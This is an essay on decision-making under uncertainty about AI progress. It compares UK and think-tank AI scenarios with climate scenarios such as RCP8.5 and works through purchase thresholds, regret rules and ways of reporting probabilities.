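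At £10 million, every row favours buying, but that is reassuring only to someone who already thinks the chance is roughly this size. A colleague who puts it at 5 per cent would expect to lose £5 million by buying, and nothing in either set of scenarios shows that she is wrong. The range alone therefore does not settle even the cheaper purchase. The case for buying depends on a judgement that the chance exceeds one in ten, which people with very different views of AI may share.

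A department can use an unweighted range to make a decision without any such judgement if one choice is better in every scenario. If the cheaper back-ups also save £15 million in ordinary computer failures whatever happens to AI, the department should buy them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that GO-Science advises departments to look for actions that recur across the scenarios. That is good advice, but these are the easy cases, and a department would often want to take such actions anyway.

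Another rule avoids probabilities altogether by choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A department that buys the £30 million system regrets spending £30 million if progress doesn't accelerate. One that doesn't buy it regrets losing a net £70 million if progress does. Under this rule the department should therefore buy the system, as it should at any price below £50 million. The answer is the same whether acceleration has a 40 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance, so whoever chose to include that scenario effectively makes the decision.

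The department might do better to prepare the £30 million system now and install it only if progress starts to accelerate. If preparation costs £5 million, the department spends that whatever happens and gains a further £70 million if progress accelerates. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above about 7 per cent (5 ÷ 70), rather than the 30 per cent needed to justify installing the system now. If the warning comes too late half the time, the threshold doubles to about 14 per cent. GO-Science encourages this kind of planning when it asks departments how they would know which future was arriving and what they would need to measure.

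### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

The SRES team could fairly argue that nobody had ever predicted a century of emissions. The AI scenarios cover only about four years, and forecasters can test their accuracy over periods almost as long, so the claim that the future is unknowable is a weaker reason to withhold probabilities. A short horizon also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Climate researchers took 15 years to replace RCP8.5, and a similar delay would be several times longer than any AI scenario described here.

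Climate scenarios also share a unit, radiative forcing, which lets anyone see how high RCP8.5 stands among them. Nobody can place "Progress Accelerates" this way. The obvious candidate for a unit is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used it to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers, but their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what task length would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, and to extrapolate the speedup minus 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that figure is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, which means programmers are three times as fast as they would be without AI.

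Computing power looks more like a physical quantity, but the Centre for Future Generations warns that its growth and the growth of capability "are not directly correlated". In its scenarios, the computing power for the largest training run starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in the slowest case and 3.5-fold in the fastest, a modest difference given how far apart the scenarios end. Test scores also have a ceiling, whereas radiative forcing can rise past the 8.5 watts per square metre used in climate scenarios. RE-Bench has a theoretical maximum of 2, and the centre expects it to stop being informative before scores reach 1.7.

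Forecasts of AI also change much faster than forecasts of emissions. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI was around 2070. It had moved to 2030 by late 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022, then back to the end of 2030 in January 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's date for AI replacing programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of newly tested models. In August the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that they inferred from METR's report in November. They now suspect that something in the model is wrong.

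A government report that spends a year in review could hardly publish such numbers before they went out of date. But a scenario without numbers can also go out of date. In the slowest scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress has "further plateaued" by late 2026, but METR found progress at Anthropic running at double speed at that time.

Far fewer people also influence the course of AI than influence emissions. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program doubted that published probabilities could much affect global emissions, because the readers would need enormous influence over them. A handful of companies and two or three governments might determine whether AI progress accelerates by 2030, and their staff read the forecasts. A high probability might persuade them to slow down, as Lifland and his co-authors urge, or to race harder. Marcus suspected a third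 effect, that stories of imminent superhuman AI help OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. The concern in the SRES about forecasting its own readers' behaviour is therefore better founded for AI than for emissions. It still doesn't apply to the department with the back-ups, which has no more control over AI companies than a town has over the world's power stations.

Finally, emissions have been well below the highest pathway, whereas AI has so far progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and events that they promised within six months mostly arrived within six to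 18 months. The fact that climate researchers dropped their highest pathway is therefore not a good reason for an AI assessment to drop its fastest scenario.

Yet emissions also grew faster between 2000 and 2008 than in even the highest SRES scenario. This helped make RCP8.5 look reasonable, but the pace did not last. Eighteen months of faster AI progress than expected is good evidence that forecasters were too cautious in 2025, but weaker evidence that they are too cautious now, particularly since some have sharply revised their forecasts.

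### Ways to report a range, and what they cost

Authors can tell readers more than that a future can't be ruled out, even without giving a percentage. The table below lists invented statements about the chance that AI progress accelerates by 2030 and shows what the department with the back-ups could conclude from each.

| Statement in the assessment | System costing £10 million | System costing £30 million |
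|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule it out" | No answer | No answer |
| "Unlikely", defined as less than one in three | No answer | No answer |
| "More than one in ten" | Buy | No answer |
| "Between 12 and 25 per cent" | Buy | Don't buy |
| "40 per cent without a deliberate slowdown, 5 per cent with one" | Buy unless a slowdown is more than 86% likely | Buy only if a slowdown is less than 29% likely |

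A likelihood word is easy to agree on, but it helps only if its boundary is near the threshold for a real decision. "Unlikely" covers everything from a remote possibility to nearly one in three, so it doesn't rule out either purchase. "More than one in ten" requires less precision than a percentage and is more useful to this reader. To choose such boundaries well, authors would have to ask departments which decisions they face. This takes time and would probably produce different boundaries for different departments.

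Giving probabilities also causes problems, as the public argument about AI catastrophe shows. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of "doom" from prominent people, including 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99 from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates refer to extinction, others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton himself said that anyone giving such figures was "just making a wild guess". Many readers would group an official percentage with these estimates, however carefully a panel had produced it. Defining the event precisely would help, and so would a range that shows how far the panel disagreed.

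Conditional probabilities suit AI because a few readers' decisions can greatly affect the outcome. The table's last row gives estimates of what the technology will do under each policy, but not how likely each policy is. A government that could order a slowdown can compare the two figures to see how much difference it might make. The department can't order one, so it has to judge how likely a slowdown is. At even odds, the overall chance is 22.5 per cent, so the department should buy only the cheaper system.

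The drawback is that people forget the condition. Lifland and his co-authors made their November forecasts on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their title omits this condition and says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All". An assessment should therefore keep the two figures in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes one has to cut out the other.

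If a report gives the date of its next revision, readers know how long to trust its scenarios. Revisions can take longer than planned, even for a small group with no officials to consult. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned an update every quarter, but its second-quarter update appeared in mid-August. Regular revision also gives critics more chances to declare that a forecast has failed, as Marcus did. The best protection is to publish the same statistic every time, beside its earlier values, as the AI Futures Project did in January 2026 after newspapers had confused its modes with its medians. A government might manage a full report every two years, with a short note every six months listing the scenarios that events have made obsolete.

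The easiest change is to state what each scenario is for. GO-Science calls its scenarios "stretching", meaning that it built them to challenge policies, but this description covers the whole set. A hospital might use Take-Off to find where its systems could fail, while a finance ministry might use Slow Burn to see what happens if promised savings never arrive. A line under each title could explain the scenario's purpose. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that this line should also appear with the data and charts, because few people who reuse a scenario go back to the document that introduced it.

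It is harder to keep the stress test separate from the reference case, the future a department assumes when it budgets. GO-Science offers one set of scenarios both as a "shared baseline" for government and as a way to find out where policies fail. Problems with RCP8.5 arose when researchers used that single pathway for both purposes. If departments have no separate reference case, some will budget for Take-Off because it is the most vivid scenario, and others will ignore it because they can't afford to plan for it.

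Choosing the reference case would require the judgement of likelihood that GO-Science declined to make. The choice would attract lobbying, and users might neglect the other scenarios, as they did when IS92a became the default for climate studies. The reference case would also need replacing often. A department could limit the harm by using it only for spending that can be reversed within a year or two, and by testing anything more permanent, such as a new hospital's computer system, against Take-Off and Slow Burn as well.
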